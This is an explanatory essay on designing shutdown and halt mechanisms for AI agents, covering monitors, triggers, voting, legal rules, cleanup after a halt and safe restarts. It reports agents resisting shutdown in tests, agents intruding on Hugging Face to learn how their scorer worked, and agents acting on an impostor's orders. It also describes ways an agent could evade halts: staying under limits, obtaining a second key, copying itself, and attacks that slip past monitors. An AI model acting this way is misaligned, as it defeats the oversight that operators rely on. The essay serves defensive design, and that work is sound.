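Unlike a refinery, an agent may be able to learn how its shutdown system works, either by reading the halt procedure in the company's files or by inferring it from refused requests. It may also resist shutdown, as some models did in the contrived tests by Schlatter and colleagues.

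There is a good argument that independence is still enough. An agent that has read the whole procedure still can't charge a customer once the payment company has rejected its only key. On this view, the company should focus on making sure that there is only one key and that the agent can't create another.

The argument against giving an agent this knowledge is that the agent could use it before a halt. It could stay just below the limit that triggers a halt, obtain a second key, or start a copy on another server. It could also act while the protections are down. The formulas used for industrial plants assume that dangers arise independently of faults in the protection. In the login example, 5% of the agent's errors fell during an outage. If all ten did, the rate would be 10 × 1 × 1 × 0.05, or one harmful event every two years instead of one every 34, even though no component had become less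 reliable.

If the agent program skips the gate during an outage, an agent that keeps retrying a refused charge will tend to get it through then, even if the agent isn't scheming.

In the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face, the defences that stopped OpenAI's agents were independent of OpenAI's test, but they acted only after the agents had got in. An outside investigation that Perez cites found that the agents' main motive seemed to be understanding how the automated program that scored them worked. Perez concludes that any stop may fail and proposes redundancy and fallbacks that don't rely on AI.

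Independence is therefore necessary but probably not sufficient for a capable agent. The company can also make the shutdown layer harder to anticipate by checking refunds at random, which would help catch the wrong $49 refunds that stay under the $50 approval limit. If staff review a random 5% of refunds and recognise every wrong one they review, the chance that 50 wrong refunds all escape is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8%. Learning the rule wouldn't help the agent avoid review, because the rule doesn't determine which refunds staff will check. The agent could still raise its chance of escaping detection by sending fewer wrong refunds, but that would also reduce the harm.

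## When to halt, how fast, and who may order it

A halt can come too late even if it is completely independent of the agent. Plant engineers work out the process safety time, which is the interval between a fault and the accident it will cause if no protection acts. In the hypothetical reactor, the temperature climbs 2°C a minute from 150°C once the oil valve sticks. The reaction runs out of control at 190°C, so the process safety time is 20 minutes. The automatic shutdown acts at 170°C, which leaves ten minutes to cut off the oil.

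If the temperature rose 40°C a minute, the shutdown would have only 30 seconds. A valve that took 40 seconds to close would be too slow, even if it closed properly in every test. Engineers also leave a margin. A common rule of thumb is to finish the shutdown within half the process safety time.

### Three minutes or sixteen seconds

Halting an agent takes four steps: detecting the fault, deciding to halt, transmitting the order, and letting the current action finish. All four must fit within the process safety time. Suppose the billing agent now takes six seconds per customer, faster than before, and starts to overcharge.

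| Step | A person decides | Software decides |
|---|---|---|
| A monitor detects an overcharge | 5 seconds | 5 seconds |
| Decision to halt | 170 seconds | Almost none |
| The order reaches the payment company | 5 seconds | 5 seconds |
| The current customer's charge finishes | 6 seconds | 6 seconds |
| Total | 186 seconds | 16 seconds |
| Further customers mishandled | 31 | About 3 |

The person needs 170 seconds to open the alert, compare a few bills and log in. Whether that is fast enough depends on how much harm the company will accept. If a halt counts as successful when it comes before the fiftieth overcharge, the person has 294 seconds from the first one, which is enough. With ten sub-agents working at once, the fiftieth overcharge comes after 24 seconds, so only the automatic halt is fast enough. If the company can't accept even one overcharge, no halt is fast enough, and the company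 has to check each amount before the charge runs.

If detection is slow, the agent may finish before anyone knows to halt it. The agent needs 100 minutes to bill all 1,000 customers, so staff who compare the totals every night would find the problem after the agent had finished.

OpenAI allows much more time. *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (Scribner, 2026) reports that after the Hugging Face intrusion, the company set up an AI monitor that reads its agents' reasoning and alerts staff. The staff must pause the activity unless they identify a false alarm within 30 minutes. The billing agent could mishandle 300 customers in that time. But looking back, OpenAI judges that the monitor would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. If so, 30 minutes would have been fast enough.

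The best part of OpenAI's rule is that doubt leads to a pause. Nineteenth-century railways had a similar rule. Guards clipped small explosive charges to the rail to warn approaching trains, and a driver who heard one explode had to stop. An 1898 rule book quoted by Perez required drivers to treat silence after the explosion as a danger signal.

### Choosing a trigger

The billing company could halt its agent on any of these signals.

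| Trigger | Halts the billing agent when | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Spending limit | Its charges exceed $90,000 in total | Small errors stay under the limit |
| Step limit | It takes more than 5,500 actions | A harmful run may be no longer than a normal one |
| Loop detection | It repeats a request three times with the same result | Slightly varied loops escape, and checking on a slow job looks like a loop |
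| Forbidden action | It tries to delete an old record before creating the new one | Somebody has to foresee the action |
| Anomaly monitor | Its charges look unlike past bills | Unusual but correct work also looks wrong |
| Human observation | Someone sees that it has misunderstood the task | People are slow and lose concentration |

Limits are easy to apply and fast, but crude. Suppose 1,000 customers owe $86 each, for a correct total of $86,000. The $90,000 limit stops an agent that charges ten times too much after 104 customers, but it stops one that charges 5% too much only after 996. A limit on each charge, based on the old balance, would catch both errors at the first customer.

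Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* recommends more monitoring where the stakes are high, where actions are hard to reverse, and where the agent has a wide choice of tools or a lasting memory. The billing agent meets the first two conditions because it moves money and deletes records. The report also warns that monitoring can cost about as much as running the agent, and that a badly adjusted monitor may overwhelm its operators.

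An agent program could also end a run the first time the model refuses a request. *Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents* (2026) found that several models refused a malicious request in writing, then started scouting or changing the system later in the same run. The refusal had no effect on the agent program, which kept prompting the model for the next step. Halting at the first refusal would end some legitimate runs too, because models sometimes refuse harmless requests.

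### Predicting a violation

Harm can also build up through steps that each look reasonable. An agent summarizing customer feedback might read customers' emails, save them to a file and send the file to the team with personal details still in it. *SafetyDrift* (Dhodapkar and Pishori, 2026) tried to predict violations like this a few steps ahead.

They ran an agent built on Claude Sonnet through 40 simulated tasks, ten each in data handling, communication, system administration and debugging, and repeated the tasks for a total of 357 runs and 2,947 steps. After each step they recorded the most sensitive data the agent had read so far, the most powerful kind of tool it had used, and how reversible its actions were. Fixed rules converted these measures into one of five levels: safe, mild, elevated, critical or violated. A run that reached "violated" stayed there, because some actions, such as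 sending an email, can't be undone.

Dhodapkar and Pishori then used 285 of the runs to count how often agents moved from one level to another. From "mild", an agent stayed at that level on 74% of next steps, rose to "elevated" on 13% and went straight to "violated" on 13%. From "elevated", it went to "violated" on 7%. The chance that an agent at "mild" commits a violation within two steps is therefore:

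0.13 + (0.74 × 0.13) + (0.13 × 0.07) = 0.235

The three terms cover an immediate violation, a violation after one more step at "mild", and a violation after one step at "elevated". The chance of a violation within five steps is 46%. The method uses a Markov chain, which assumes that the next level depends only on the current one. A statistical test rejected that assumption, but a version that also used the previous level detected no more violations.

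The risk varied greatly by task. In communication tasks, agents at "mild" had an 85% chance of a violation within five steps, but in system administration and debugging the chance stayed below 5% at every level. The finished monitor therefore uses separate probabilities for each type of task and intervenes when the risk passes a threshold. Dhodapkar and Pishori tested it on the remaining 72 runs, 38 of which contained a violation.

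| Monitor | Violating runs caught | Safe runs wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| SafetyDrift | 94.7% | 11.8% |
| Language model judging one step at a time | 52.6% | 38.2% |
| Language model that also receives recent steps | 57.9% | 47.1% |
| Rule that flags risky tools | 44.7% | 55.9% |

The type of task nearly determined the outcome, which makes these results less impressive. All 100 communication runs and 80 of the 100 data-handling runs ended in a violation, compared with six of the 157 technical runs. Flagging every communication and data-handling task, without looking at anything the agent did, would have worked about as well as the monitor. It would have caught 180 of the 186 violations (96.8%) and wrongly flagged 20 of the 171 safe runs (11.7%).

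The monitor may help mainly through its timing, since it waits until the agent has reached a risky level. The violation count is probably too high, because the study's rules could count an email as a leak if the agent had read sensitive data earlier, even if it had removed that data from the message.

On average, the monitor gave 3.7 steps of warning. If the billing agent takes five actions in six seconds, those steps last 4.4 seconds, which is too short even for the 16-second automatic halt. The agent program would have to hold the next action while a rule or a person checked the warning. If a coding agent takes a minute per step, the warning would come 222 seconds ahead, which is enough time for a person to halt it.

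### Missed dangers and false halts

Lowering a monitor's threshold catches more dangers but causes more spurious trips. Letting several monitors vote, as plants do with sensors, can reduce both kinds of error. Suppose each of three monitors misses 20% of dangerous runs and wrongly flags 5% of safe ones, and their errors are independent. If two must agree to halt a run, the vote misses a danger when at least two monitors miss it. The probability of this is 3*m*²(1 − *m*) + *m*³, where *m* is the chance that one monitor misses, which gives 10.4%.

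| Halt when | Dangerous runs missed | Safe runs halted |
|---|---|---|
| The only monitor objects | 20% | 5% |
| Any of three objects | 0.8% | 14.3% |
| Two of three object | 10.4% | 0.7% |
| All three object | 48.8% | 0.01% |

The best arrangement depends on what each error costs. Suppose one run in 500 is dangerous, a missed danger costs $20,000 and a false halt costs $50 in staff time. Requiring two monitors to vote for a halt then costs about $4.50 a run on average, against $7.40 if any monitor can halt the agent. If a missed danger costs $1 million, requiring two votes costs about $208 a run, against $23 if any monitor can halt the agent, so the company should let any monitor do so.

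Requiring two out of three independent monitors to agree detects fewer dangers than using one monitor if each misses more than half of them. The rule that flagged risky tools in the SafetyDrift test missed 55% of violations. Three independent monitors with that miss rate would miss 58% under two-out-of-three voting.

Monitors also tend to share blind spots. Scribner reports that Anthropic ran its monitoring ten times on each of 40 simulated attacks designed to get past it. The monitoring missed 20 of the attacks in every run, caught eight in every run, and caught the other 12 in only some runs. Running the same monitor again might help with those 12, but a vote among three copies would still miss the 20.

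### Stops that nobody uses

People often don't stop a task even when the danger is obvious and they have a way to stop it. Airline pilots are trained professionals with clear instructions and full authority to abandon a landing and climb away if the approach is unstable, for example because the plane is too fast or too high. They do so in only about 3% of unstable approaches, according to a Flight Safety Foundation study that Perez cites. The industry has responded with automatic warnings that are hard to ignore.

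Bystanders may also fail to stop a machine promptly. Shortly before five in the morning on 27 February 2026, Steven McCluskey fell at the bottom of an escalator at Davis station, near Boston, and the steps caught his clothing. Riders passed him for more than 20 minutes. Two briefly pulled at him, but nobody pressed the marked stop button until a transit employee did at 5:21. McCluskey died ten days later.

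Boston's transit authority then ran a campaign reminding riders to use the stop buttons. When the same escalator trapped another rider in July, somebody stopped it within about two minutes. One rescue doesn't prove that the campaign worked, but such campaigns are inexpensive. Washington's transit authority once kept its escalator buttons inconspicuous because it feared pranks, and it put up prominent signs only after an escalator strangled a rider.

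People can also misread an alarm. At DuPont's chemical plant in La Porte, Texas, in 2014, high-pressure alarms sounded during a toxic release. Operators blamed a familiar problem with the pipes, and four workers died. Billing staff who have dealt with dozens of false alerts could easily make a similar mistake.

The billing company can make its halt button easier to use by putting it next to the alert and stating what the button will do. Staff should also practise using it and know that nobody will punish them for a reasonable false alarm. The company shouldn't rely on a person to halt the agent when the danger is among the fastest.

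### Who may order a halt

The person who notices a danger often isn't the person allowed to stop the process. After a 2012 fire at Chevron's Richmond refinery, California addressed this by allowing any refinery employee to recommend a shutdown on safety grounds and the qualified operator in charge of the unit to order one.

A pause in the billing task costs much less than shutting down a refinery, so the company could let any employee order one directly. Stops with wider effects could require more authority. "Agent Kill Switch", a product from Salesforce's MuleSoft, can halt a single request, a session, an agent or a company's whole account. A clerk who takes a complaint from an overcharged customer might have permission to halt the billing agent, but not every agent in the company. The company would decide separately who may restart an agent.

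The company also has to know who is giving the order. In *Agents of Chaos* (2026), Shapira and colleagues gave agents email accounts, lasting memory, files and a chat service, and let 20 AI researchers interact with them for two weeks. The agent that shut itself down for an impostor was in this study. Perez notes that it had judged who its owner was mainly from the display name and the tone of the conversation.

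The shutdown did the least damage, because somebody could have restarted the agent. The files it deleted and the administrator rights it handed over were harder to recover. A company can therefore accept weak proof of identity for a pause but, for anything permanent, require strong proof, such as a login or a signed command that the shutdown layer checks.

Strict checks can also delay or prevent a stop. If logging in takes an extra 30 seconds, the billing agent mishandles five more customers, and an employee without an account can't stop it at all. A connected oven needs a physical switch for cases like the one Perez imagines, in which an agent overheats the oven while the only person at home is a child with no account.

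But easy access can lead to misuse. One British train operator counted 219 malicious uses of its emergency alarms in 2018, which caused more than 4,100 minutes of delay. A competitor or a bored employee could similarly disrupt the billing company by ordering needless pauses. Recording who orders each pause, and withdrawing permission from people who abuse it, would deter most of this without slowing the response to a real emergency.

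### What stopped harmful AI in 1,213 incidents

Perez studied the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near misses, to find out how often anyone stops a harmful AI system. Two AI models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, separately classified 1,400 incidents under rules Perez had written beforehand. Perez then resolved their disagreements by a set procedure and removed 187 incidents in which AI was incidental to the harm.

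In 972 of the remaining 1,213 incidents, about 80%, nothing stopped the system. Withdrawing a product after the harm was complete did not count as stopping it. Of the 241 stops, 209 came from companies, regulators, courts or infrastructure providers, and 32 from a technical cutoff built into the system.

The database catalogues harms, so it leaves out many cases in which somebody halted a system before it did any. The 80% is therefore not the failure rate of stop mechanisms.

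Perez also asked what could have stopped each system, and found no incident in which a stop was impossible in principle. In 632 of the unstopped incidents, a way to stop the system could have existed but did not. Of these, 506 (80%) lacked the legal or institutional authority for a stop, and 126 lacked the technology. Perez concludes that, for most harms, stopping AI is more a legal and institutional problem than a technical one.

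That conclusion does not hold for the 120 incidents involving agents, a category that here includes self-driving cars and robots.

| Outcome | All incidents | Incidents involving agents |
|---|---|---|
| Something stopped the system | 241 | 38 |
| A stop was available, but nobody used it | 340 | 47 |
| The technology to stop it was missing | 126 | 30 |
| The authority to stop it was missing | 506 | 5 |
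| Total | 1,213 | 120 |

In 30 of the 35 agent incidents with no stop, the technology for one was missing. Perez reports this reversal but not the number of unused stops, 47, which follows by subtraction from the other figures. Operators therefore seem most often to have failed to use a stop they had, next most often to have had no technical means of stopping the agent, and rarely to have lacked authority. This fits the case of the billing company, which is free to halt its own agent at any time.

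The numbers are small, though. Of the 30 technical gaps, 15 involved vehicles, eight involved robots and only six involved software agents. The classifications are also uncertain. The two models agreed in 80% of incidents on what had stopped the system, but in only 60% on whether a stop was feasible.

Some of that agreement is luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by dividing the agreement above chance by the most that was possible:

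κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

For feasibility, kappa was 0.32, which implies that chance alone would have produced about 41% agreement. Perez gives no agreement figure for the split between missing authority and missing technology. The rules also count deepfakes and similar content as legal gaps, which raises the share attributed to missing authority across all incidents. Few of those cases involve agents, so this probably has little effect on the figures for agents.

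### What the law requires

Article 14(4)(e) of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to have "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that brings them to a safe halt. High-risk uses include hiring and credit scoring, but a billing agent probably wouldn't qualify. The Act originally set August 2026 as the start date for most high-risk systems. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing the duties to as late as December 2027, or August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

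Under the Act, the developer must build in a way to stop the system, and the company using it must suspend use if it has reason to think there is a risk. According to Perez, the Act gives no public authority the power to trigger the stop. It also doesn't specify what evidence justifies a halt or how quickly the system must stop. Perez examined 40 laws, standards and company policies on AI and found binding stop requirements in only seven.

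The United States has no federal law of this kind. The AI Kill Switch Act, which Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced in July 2026, was still in the House Homeland Security Committee in late November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the current session ends. It would apply to systems that cost over $100 million in computing to train and earned their operator at least $500 million in the previous year.

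A proposed US bill would require companies to be able to slow or shut down the AI systems it covers, and the Department of Homeland Security could order them to do so. One ground for an order would be a "loss-of-control scenario", which Rozen (2026), in *AI ‘kill switch’ bill floated by US House lawmakers*, describes as a risky action that the developer did not intend. A company that defied an emergency order could face a penalty of $20 million a day.

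The bill would give companies 15 days to report an incident, so the government's power would be better suited to dangers that last for weeks than to ones that cause damage in minutes. It might not have covered the Hugging Face intrusion, which OpenAI disclosed two days before Lieu and Moran introduced the bill. The bill excludes incidents during structured testing and covers only systems that a company offers to others, and the intrusion began in a test, with a model that OpenAI had not released.

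## What a halt leaves half done

Halting an agent may leave a dangerous situation in place. Perez imagines an agent that diverts electricity from a country's desalination plants to its own computing. Halting it wouldn't immediately restore the full water supply, because the plants need days to return to full capacity. Customer 413 is a smaller example, since the old system may bill them again tonight even if the agent has stopped.

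Whether a state is safe therefore depends on what will happen automatically while the agent is off, and how soon. If the old system runs its billing at midnight, staff have 14 hours to sort out customer 413 after a halt at 10 am, but only five minutes after a halt at 11:55 pm on a Friday.

### Three ways to stop a machine

IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, divides stops into three categories. Schneider Electric's *What are the 3 stop categories according to EN60204-1?* summarises them, and each has a rough equivalent for the billing agent.

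| Category | Machine | Billing agent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The power to the moving parts goes off at once | The company revokes the agent's credentials and kills its program, wherever it is in the task |
| 1 | The controls bring the machine to a stop, then the power goes off | The agent program finishes or abandons the current customer, then loses its credentials |
| 2 | The controls bring the machine to a stop, and the power stays on | The agent program stops between customers but keeps its credentials and its place |

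An emergency stop normally has to be category 0 or 1, depending on a risk assessment of the machine. The standard allows an exception where cutting the power would create a new danger. For example, a crane that lifts steel with an electromagnet drops its load when the current stops. If the power stays on, something has to monitor the stopped machine and cut the power safely if it moves. A paused agent that still holds a payment key needs the same supervision, such as a program that revokes the key if the agent makes another charge.

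A category 1 stop leaves less work half done than a category 0 stop, but a faulty agent keeps its working credentials a little longer. At six seconds per customer that risk is small, provided the company sets a deadline, for example by revoking the key after 15 seconds even if the agent program hasn't finished.

### Lac-Mégantic

On the evening of 5 July 2013, an engineer parked a train carrying 7.7 million litres of crude oil on a slope at Nantes, Quebec, about seven miles from the town of Lac-Mégantic. The engineer set hand brakes, which press on the wheels mechanically, on the five locomotives and two other cars. The locomotives' air brakes were also on, but they held only while a compressor on the lead locomotive replaced the air that leaked out.

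Railway rules required the hand brakes alone to hold the Lac-Mégantic train. The engineer tested them with the locomotives' air brakes still on, so the train didn't move and the test seemed to succeed. According to the Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Lac-Mégantic runaway train and derailment investigation summary*, the train had seven hand brakes applied but needed at least 17, and possibly as many as 26.

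Shortly before midnight, the lead locomotive caught fire. Firefighters put out the fire by cutting off the locomotive's fuel, and they switched off its electrical breakers. The Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Railway Investigation Report R13D0054* notes that both steps followed the railway's instructions. The firefighters discussed the train with the railway's traffic controller, a qualified engineer who had experience securing trains at Nantes, and then everyone left.

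With the engine off, the compressor had stopped too, so the air pressure fell by about one pound per square inch a minute. A faster drop would have automatically applied the brakes on every car. About an hour later the train began to roll. It reached 65 miles an hour and derailed in the centre of Lac-Mégantic, where the fire and explosions killed 47 people. The locomotives came to rest on a rising slope beyond the town. An hour and a half later, some of them rolled back towards it, and railway officials had to tighten the locomotives' hand brakes.

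Shutting down the engine was a reasonable response to a fire, but it was disastrous because the engine was also keeping the train in place.

An agent program can have a second job of this kind. Suppose the billing agent's program sends the old system a message every ten minutes to leave the current customer out of its nightly run. Killing the program stops the messages, so the exemption lapses and the old system charges customer 413 again at midnight. Expiry unless renewed is a good safeguard for a payment key, because it prevents charges, but a bad one for an exemption like this, because it causes them. Before anyone needs to halt an agent, its operators should list everything its program keeps going and decide what will take over each item.

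### When the stopping manoeuvre does the harm

A controlled stop can also go wrong if the software misclassifies what has happened. On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a car hit a pedestrian and threw her in front of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise. The taxi ran over her and stopped. According to Fortune (2024), its software then wrongly classified the accident as a side-impact collision and began to pull over with the woman pinned underneath, dragging her 20 feet. She survived with severe injuries.

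Pulling over is usually sensible because a car stopped in a traffic lane endangers others. According to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*, an engineering consultancy thought the taxi had moved on instead of making an emergency stop because it had failed to detect where the woman was, which part of the car had hit her, and its own position.

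The billing company would run the same risk if it halted an agent for misreading balances and then let the agent decide how to finish customer 413. It would be better to cut off the agent at once and leave the cleanup to a small, fixed program with its own credentials. That program might only be able to mark an old record "do not bill". The agent then gets a category 0 stop, while the task still comes to a controlled end.

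### Kinds of unfinished work

Perez notes that a halted agent leaves behind scheduled tasks and instructions it has already sent, and that a clean stop has to close each one in turn. Checking that every component has stopped won't reveal all of them, because some exist only as records in other people's systems.

| What the halt leaves | Example | If nobody acts |
|---|---|---|
| Records that disagree | The payment company has customer 413's money, but the old record shows a debt | The old system charges again |
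| A lock | The agent reserved a record so that nobody else could edit it | Staff can't correct the record |
| Money moved on one side only | The agent took $500 from one account and stopped before paying it into another | The account holder's rent payment fails |
| Open access | The agent made a private folder public to copy a file | Anyone can read the folder |
| A promise | The agent told a customer to expect a refund by Friday | Friday comes and there is no refund |
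| Partial results | A second agent totals the new billing system at noon | Managers plan around 413 customers instead of 1,000 |

Access left open is the most urgent of these problems because it may already be causing harm. Staff have until Friday to keep the promise, but it is easy to miss because no database shows an error.

Many systems release a lock after a set time so that a crashed program can't block others forever. If the lock expires too soon, however, another program may edit a half-finished record. When one agent is halted, other agents may also keep using its partial results because halting it doesn't stop them. To prevent this, the new billing system could mark each customer as incomplete until the agent has finished all five actions, and other agents could ignore incomplete customers.

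### Halting the billing agent at each step

The consequences of a halt depend on which of the five actions for a customer it follows.

| Halt comes after | State of the customer | How long it can wait |
|---|---|---|
| Reading | Nothing has changed | Indefinitely |
| Creating | Two live records, balance unpaid | Until either system next sends bills |
| Sending the charge, before a reply | Two live records, balance possibly paid | Until either system next sends bills |
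| Confirmation of the charge | Two live records, balance paid, old record shows it as unpaid | Until the old system next sends bills |
| Deleting | Moved and paid, but not informed | A few days |
| Emailing | Finished | Indefinitely |

If each of the five actions takes equally long, and a halt lets the current one finish, two halts in five leave a customer with live records in both systems. That may be acceptable for one agent. With ten sub-agents working independently, the company should expect a halt to leave about four customers in this state, and the chance that it leaves none is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%.

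Changing the order of the work makes nearly every halt much less urgent. Suppose the agent first marks the old record "do not bill", and the mark stays until somebody removes it. A halt at any later step then leaves a customer whom the old system won't charge. The company may collect some money late, but the old system's nightly run won't make it collect twice from that customer. The mark adds one action per customer. The new record could also stay inactive until the agent has finished, so that the new system sends no bill in the meantime.

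### Making work easier to interrupt

The gap between customers is a natural stopping point, and the company should keep the work between such points small. Suppose the agent instead did the same work in a different order, creating all 1,000 new records, then making all the charges, then doing the deletions. Halting it after the 413th charge would leave all 1,000 customers in both systems, rather than just one customer to repair. An agent that writes its own scripts may well choose this order because it is simpler to program, so the company has to specify that it finish each customer before starting the next.

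When a halt interrupts a customer's move, the clean-up program needs a rule for whether to finish or abandon it. If the agent hasn't sent the charge, the program can delete the new record, remove the "do not bill" mark and leave the customer in the old system. If the payment company has confirmed the charge, finishing the move is usually easier. If the outcome of the charge is unknown, the program should leave the mark in place and wait for the payment company's answer.

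One exception to finishing after a charge is when staff halted the agent because they suspected overcharging. The old record is then their evidence of what customer 413 owed, and deleting it to complete the move would make any refund harder to calculate.

These rules work only if the program can find out how far the agent got, and a log of completed actions isn't enough. If the agent program crashes while waiting for the payment company, that log will have no entry for the charge, even though the money may have moved. The agent program should therefore write an entry before each action and another when it receives the result. Database software uses a similar method, write-ahead logging, to recover after a crash. If the log shows an intended charge but no result, staff should ask the payment company whether the charge went through. If there is no entry, the agent program never sent the charge.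 The log has to be stored outside the agent program, or it may be lost along with the program.

Staff also need a short hand-over note, which software can assemble from the log. For customer 413 it might read: "Halted at 10:42. Charge of $86 confirmed. Old record still exists and is marked 'do not bill'. No email sent. 587 customers not started. The old system sends bills at midnight." The model can add its own explanation, but this should be labelled as the model's, because the model may have misunderstood what happened.

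People need such a note even when they have the complete record. In its early account to some regulators, Cruise said only that the taxi had stopped after hitting the woman. An outside review that Cruise later published found that staff had shown officials, or tried to show them, a 45-second video of the whole accident but had not told them about the dragging.

### Preventing duplicate actions

A resumed agent may repeat an action it has already taken. Suppose the payment company takes customer 413's $86, but its confirmation never reaches the agent program. The resumed program finds no result in the log and sends the charge again. Customers can also be charged twice without a halt. If the network loses the confirmation for 1% of charges and the program always retries once, ten of the 1,000 customers pay twice.

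Some actions are harmless to repeat. Setting a balance to zero has the same effect whether the agent does it once or five times, so it is idempotent. Subtracting $86 from a balance is not. A request key can make a charge idempotent:

1. Before the first attempt, the agent program creates a key for this charge, such as "migration-413-charge", and writes it in the log.
2. It sends the key to the payment company along with the request.
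3. The payment company makes the charge and stores the key with the result.
4. If the same key arrives again, the payment company returns the stored result and takes no money.

A payment company uses an idempotency key to recognize repeated requests, so every retry of a charge must carry the same key. A program that generates a new key for each retry has no protection against charging the customer twice. A language model that restarts may word the request differently or change the amount, so the agent program, rather than the model, should build the key from the task, the customer and the action. If a known key arrives with a new amount, the payment company should reject the request.

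Request keys also have limits. If a payment company keeps keys for only 24 hours, it would treat a retry on Monday after a halt on Friday as a new charge. Many email systems have no such keys, so a retry could send a customer a second email, which can't be undone.

After a long halt, the agent program has to check the current state of the systems it was changing. For customer 413, it can search the payment company's records for the charge, look for the customer in both billing systems and search the mail service for the email. If a clerk has deleted the old record in the meantime, the program can skip the deletion. The check has to come just before the change, as it does for an approved action that has waited in a queue.

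### Whether models adapt to an interruption

Even if the program supplies the current facts, the model still has to use them. *When Users Change Their Mind* tested something close to this with 165 tasks on copies of five kinds of website, including an online shop, a map and a discussion forum. The researchers altered each task's instructions so that a detail was missing, wrong or unnecessary. Each agent worked until it had taken 60% of the steps it would have taken under the altered instructions, and then received a message correcting them. It could take up to 30 more actions.

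When the message added a missing detail, the agent built on Claude Opus 4.5 completed 91 of the 165 tasks (55%), compared with 22 without the message. Agents built on the other five models completed about 23% to 44%. Most of the successes came within ten actions of the message, so an agent that hasn't adapted by then probably won't.

One agent was comparing walking and driving times on a map when the user changed the starting point. The agent acknowledged the message but left the old starting point in the form, so it reported times for the wrong route. A billing agent could make the same mistake by acknowledging that customer 413 has paid and then submitting a charge form it had already filled in.

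These success rates don't show how much damage the interruptions did, because the study didn't test agents that had the right instructions from the start. Some of the tasks may have been too hard anyway. The tasks that agents could complete without the message give a better indication. Claude Opus 4.5 failed one of its 22 such tasks when interrupted, while Mistral Large 3 failed five of 14. The numbers are small, but they suggest that an interruption can make a weaker model fail a task it could otherwise complete.

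The effect of timing is less clear. When the message came four-fifths of the way through the task instead of one-fifth, Claude Opus 4.5 did better (57%, up from 47%) and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did slightly worse (42%, down from 47%). The study concludes that smaller models suffer more from late interruptions, but this is doubtful because it prints identical figures for different models at several points. All six models date from 2025, and current ones would probably do better. The study also left the websites unchanged during the interruption, whereas an agent that resumes after a real halt may find that other people have altered them.

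A halt can also come in the middle of a model's reasoning. In *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?*, Wu, Miroyan and colleagues (2026) gave models math and programming problems and interrupted them at points between 10% and 90% of the way through their usual reasoning. The main tests used three fairly small open models and three kinds of interruption.

| Interruption | What happened |
|---|---|
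| Answer now | Earlier interruptions generally gave less accurate answers. On hard problems, models often kept reasoning inside the answer, which grew up to ten times longer |
| Hurry up | On hard problems, some models gave up reasoning almost at once, and accuracy fell by up to 30% |
| Here is a correction | Accuracy fell by up to 60% when the correction came late |

In the first result, some models that had to end their reasoning continued it in the comments of the code they were writing, which suggests that a model may not reliably stop itself. An agent program avoids this problem by cutting off the model's output.

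The second result matters for controlled stops, because an operator who tells an agent to wrap up quickly may get worse decisions just when a mistake leaves a customer half moved. This is another reason to let a fixed program do the cleanup.

Errors after corrections usually arose because the model treated the correction as suspect. It went back to the original problem, found the conflict and often carried on as before. Wu and colleagues attribute roughly 80% of these errors to this behaviour, although one of the three models, GPT-OSS, rarely showed it. They then added a few sentences, written as if by the model, stating that it had verified the correction. This solved the problem on the easier mathematics but only partly on the harder problems. A model that accepts any correction with the right words attached would presumably accept a false one, so the agent program has to control who can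 add those words.

The models had no tools, and Wu and colleagues expect the results to carry over to agents but have not shown that they do. An agent program can avoid much of the difficulty by discarding the interrupted reasoning and restarting that step with the corrected facts. This is wasteful on long problems, since restarting after 90% of the reasoning takes 190% of the original effort, whereas GPT-OSS never needed more than 110% to incorporate a correction to a programming problem. The waste hardly matters for a decision as short as whether to charge customer 413.

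### Resetting before restarting

A machine that restarts by itself can injure the person fixing it. OSHA, the US workplace safety agency, describes a worker who cleaned the reflector of a light-beam sensor while a robot was in automatic mode. Once the reflector was clean, the sensor signalled that the way was clear, and the robot resumed its programmed path and struck the worker.

IEC 60204-1 guards against this by separating the reset from the restart. After an emergency stop, the machine stays stopped until a person resets the device that gave the command. The reset only permits a restart, and somebody then has to start the machine deliberately. If several people have pressed stop buttons, all the buttons need resetting first. A machine that stops because it has lost contact with its wireless controls must not start again just because contact returns.

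The billing company's expiring payment key could cause an accident like the robot's. If the program that renews the key crashed and then restarted, it could issue a new key while a clerk was still repairing customer 413 by hand, and the agent would resume where it had stopped. The company can prevent this by making the program wait for a person's approval after any gap in renewals. If both the security team and a billing clerk have ordered a halt, the agent should stay stopped until both have withdrawn their orders.

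OSHA also warns that pressure to resume quickly leads people to skip startup steps and overlook where other workers are. None of the laws, standards and company policies in Perez's survey fully specifies what to preserve after a stop or when operation may resume. The return of Anthropic's two withdrawn models in June 2026 is a better guide. Anthropic first trained a classifier to block the method of bypassing safeguards that had prompted the government's order, then restored access in stages.

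The billing company could do much the same on a smaller scale. Once staff have corrected the cause of the halt and settled customer 413, they could let the agent move one customer while they compare every record by hand. If those records are right, they could let it move ten more and check those too. If those are also right, they could let it move the remaining 576.

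## Undoing what the agent has already done

If the billing agent overcharged its first 413 customers, those charges still need to be corrected after a careful restart. No single undo command will do this, because the agent's work has affected three places that need different treatment.

- The context is the record of the task that the agent program sends to the model. It is only text, so the program can cut it back to an earlier point exactly and at almost no cost.
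- Local files and processes are on the agent's own machine. The program can put them back too, provided it saved a copy first.
- The outside world is everything else, such as the payment company, the two billing systems and the customers' inboxes. Nobody can restore a customer's bank account from a saved copy, so the company needs compensating actions here.

### Checkpoints for the context and files

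*AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a checkpoint system for agents that do engineering work. Before each decision the model makes, the system saves the context and records which files have changed. If the agent gets stuck, it picks an earlier checkpoint and writes a note about what it has learned. The system then ends the run, restores the context and files from that checkpoint, removes any files created since then, and adds the note to the context. It copies earlier tool results from its log instead of running the tools again.

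AgentRewind restores only the agent's working folder. Other tools, such as CRIU, can save and restore a running process. None of these tools can take back a request that has reached another company.

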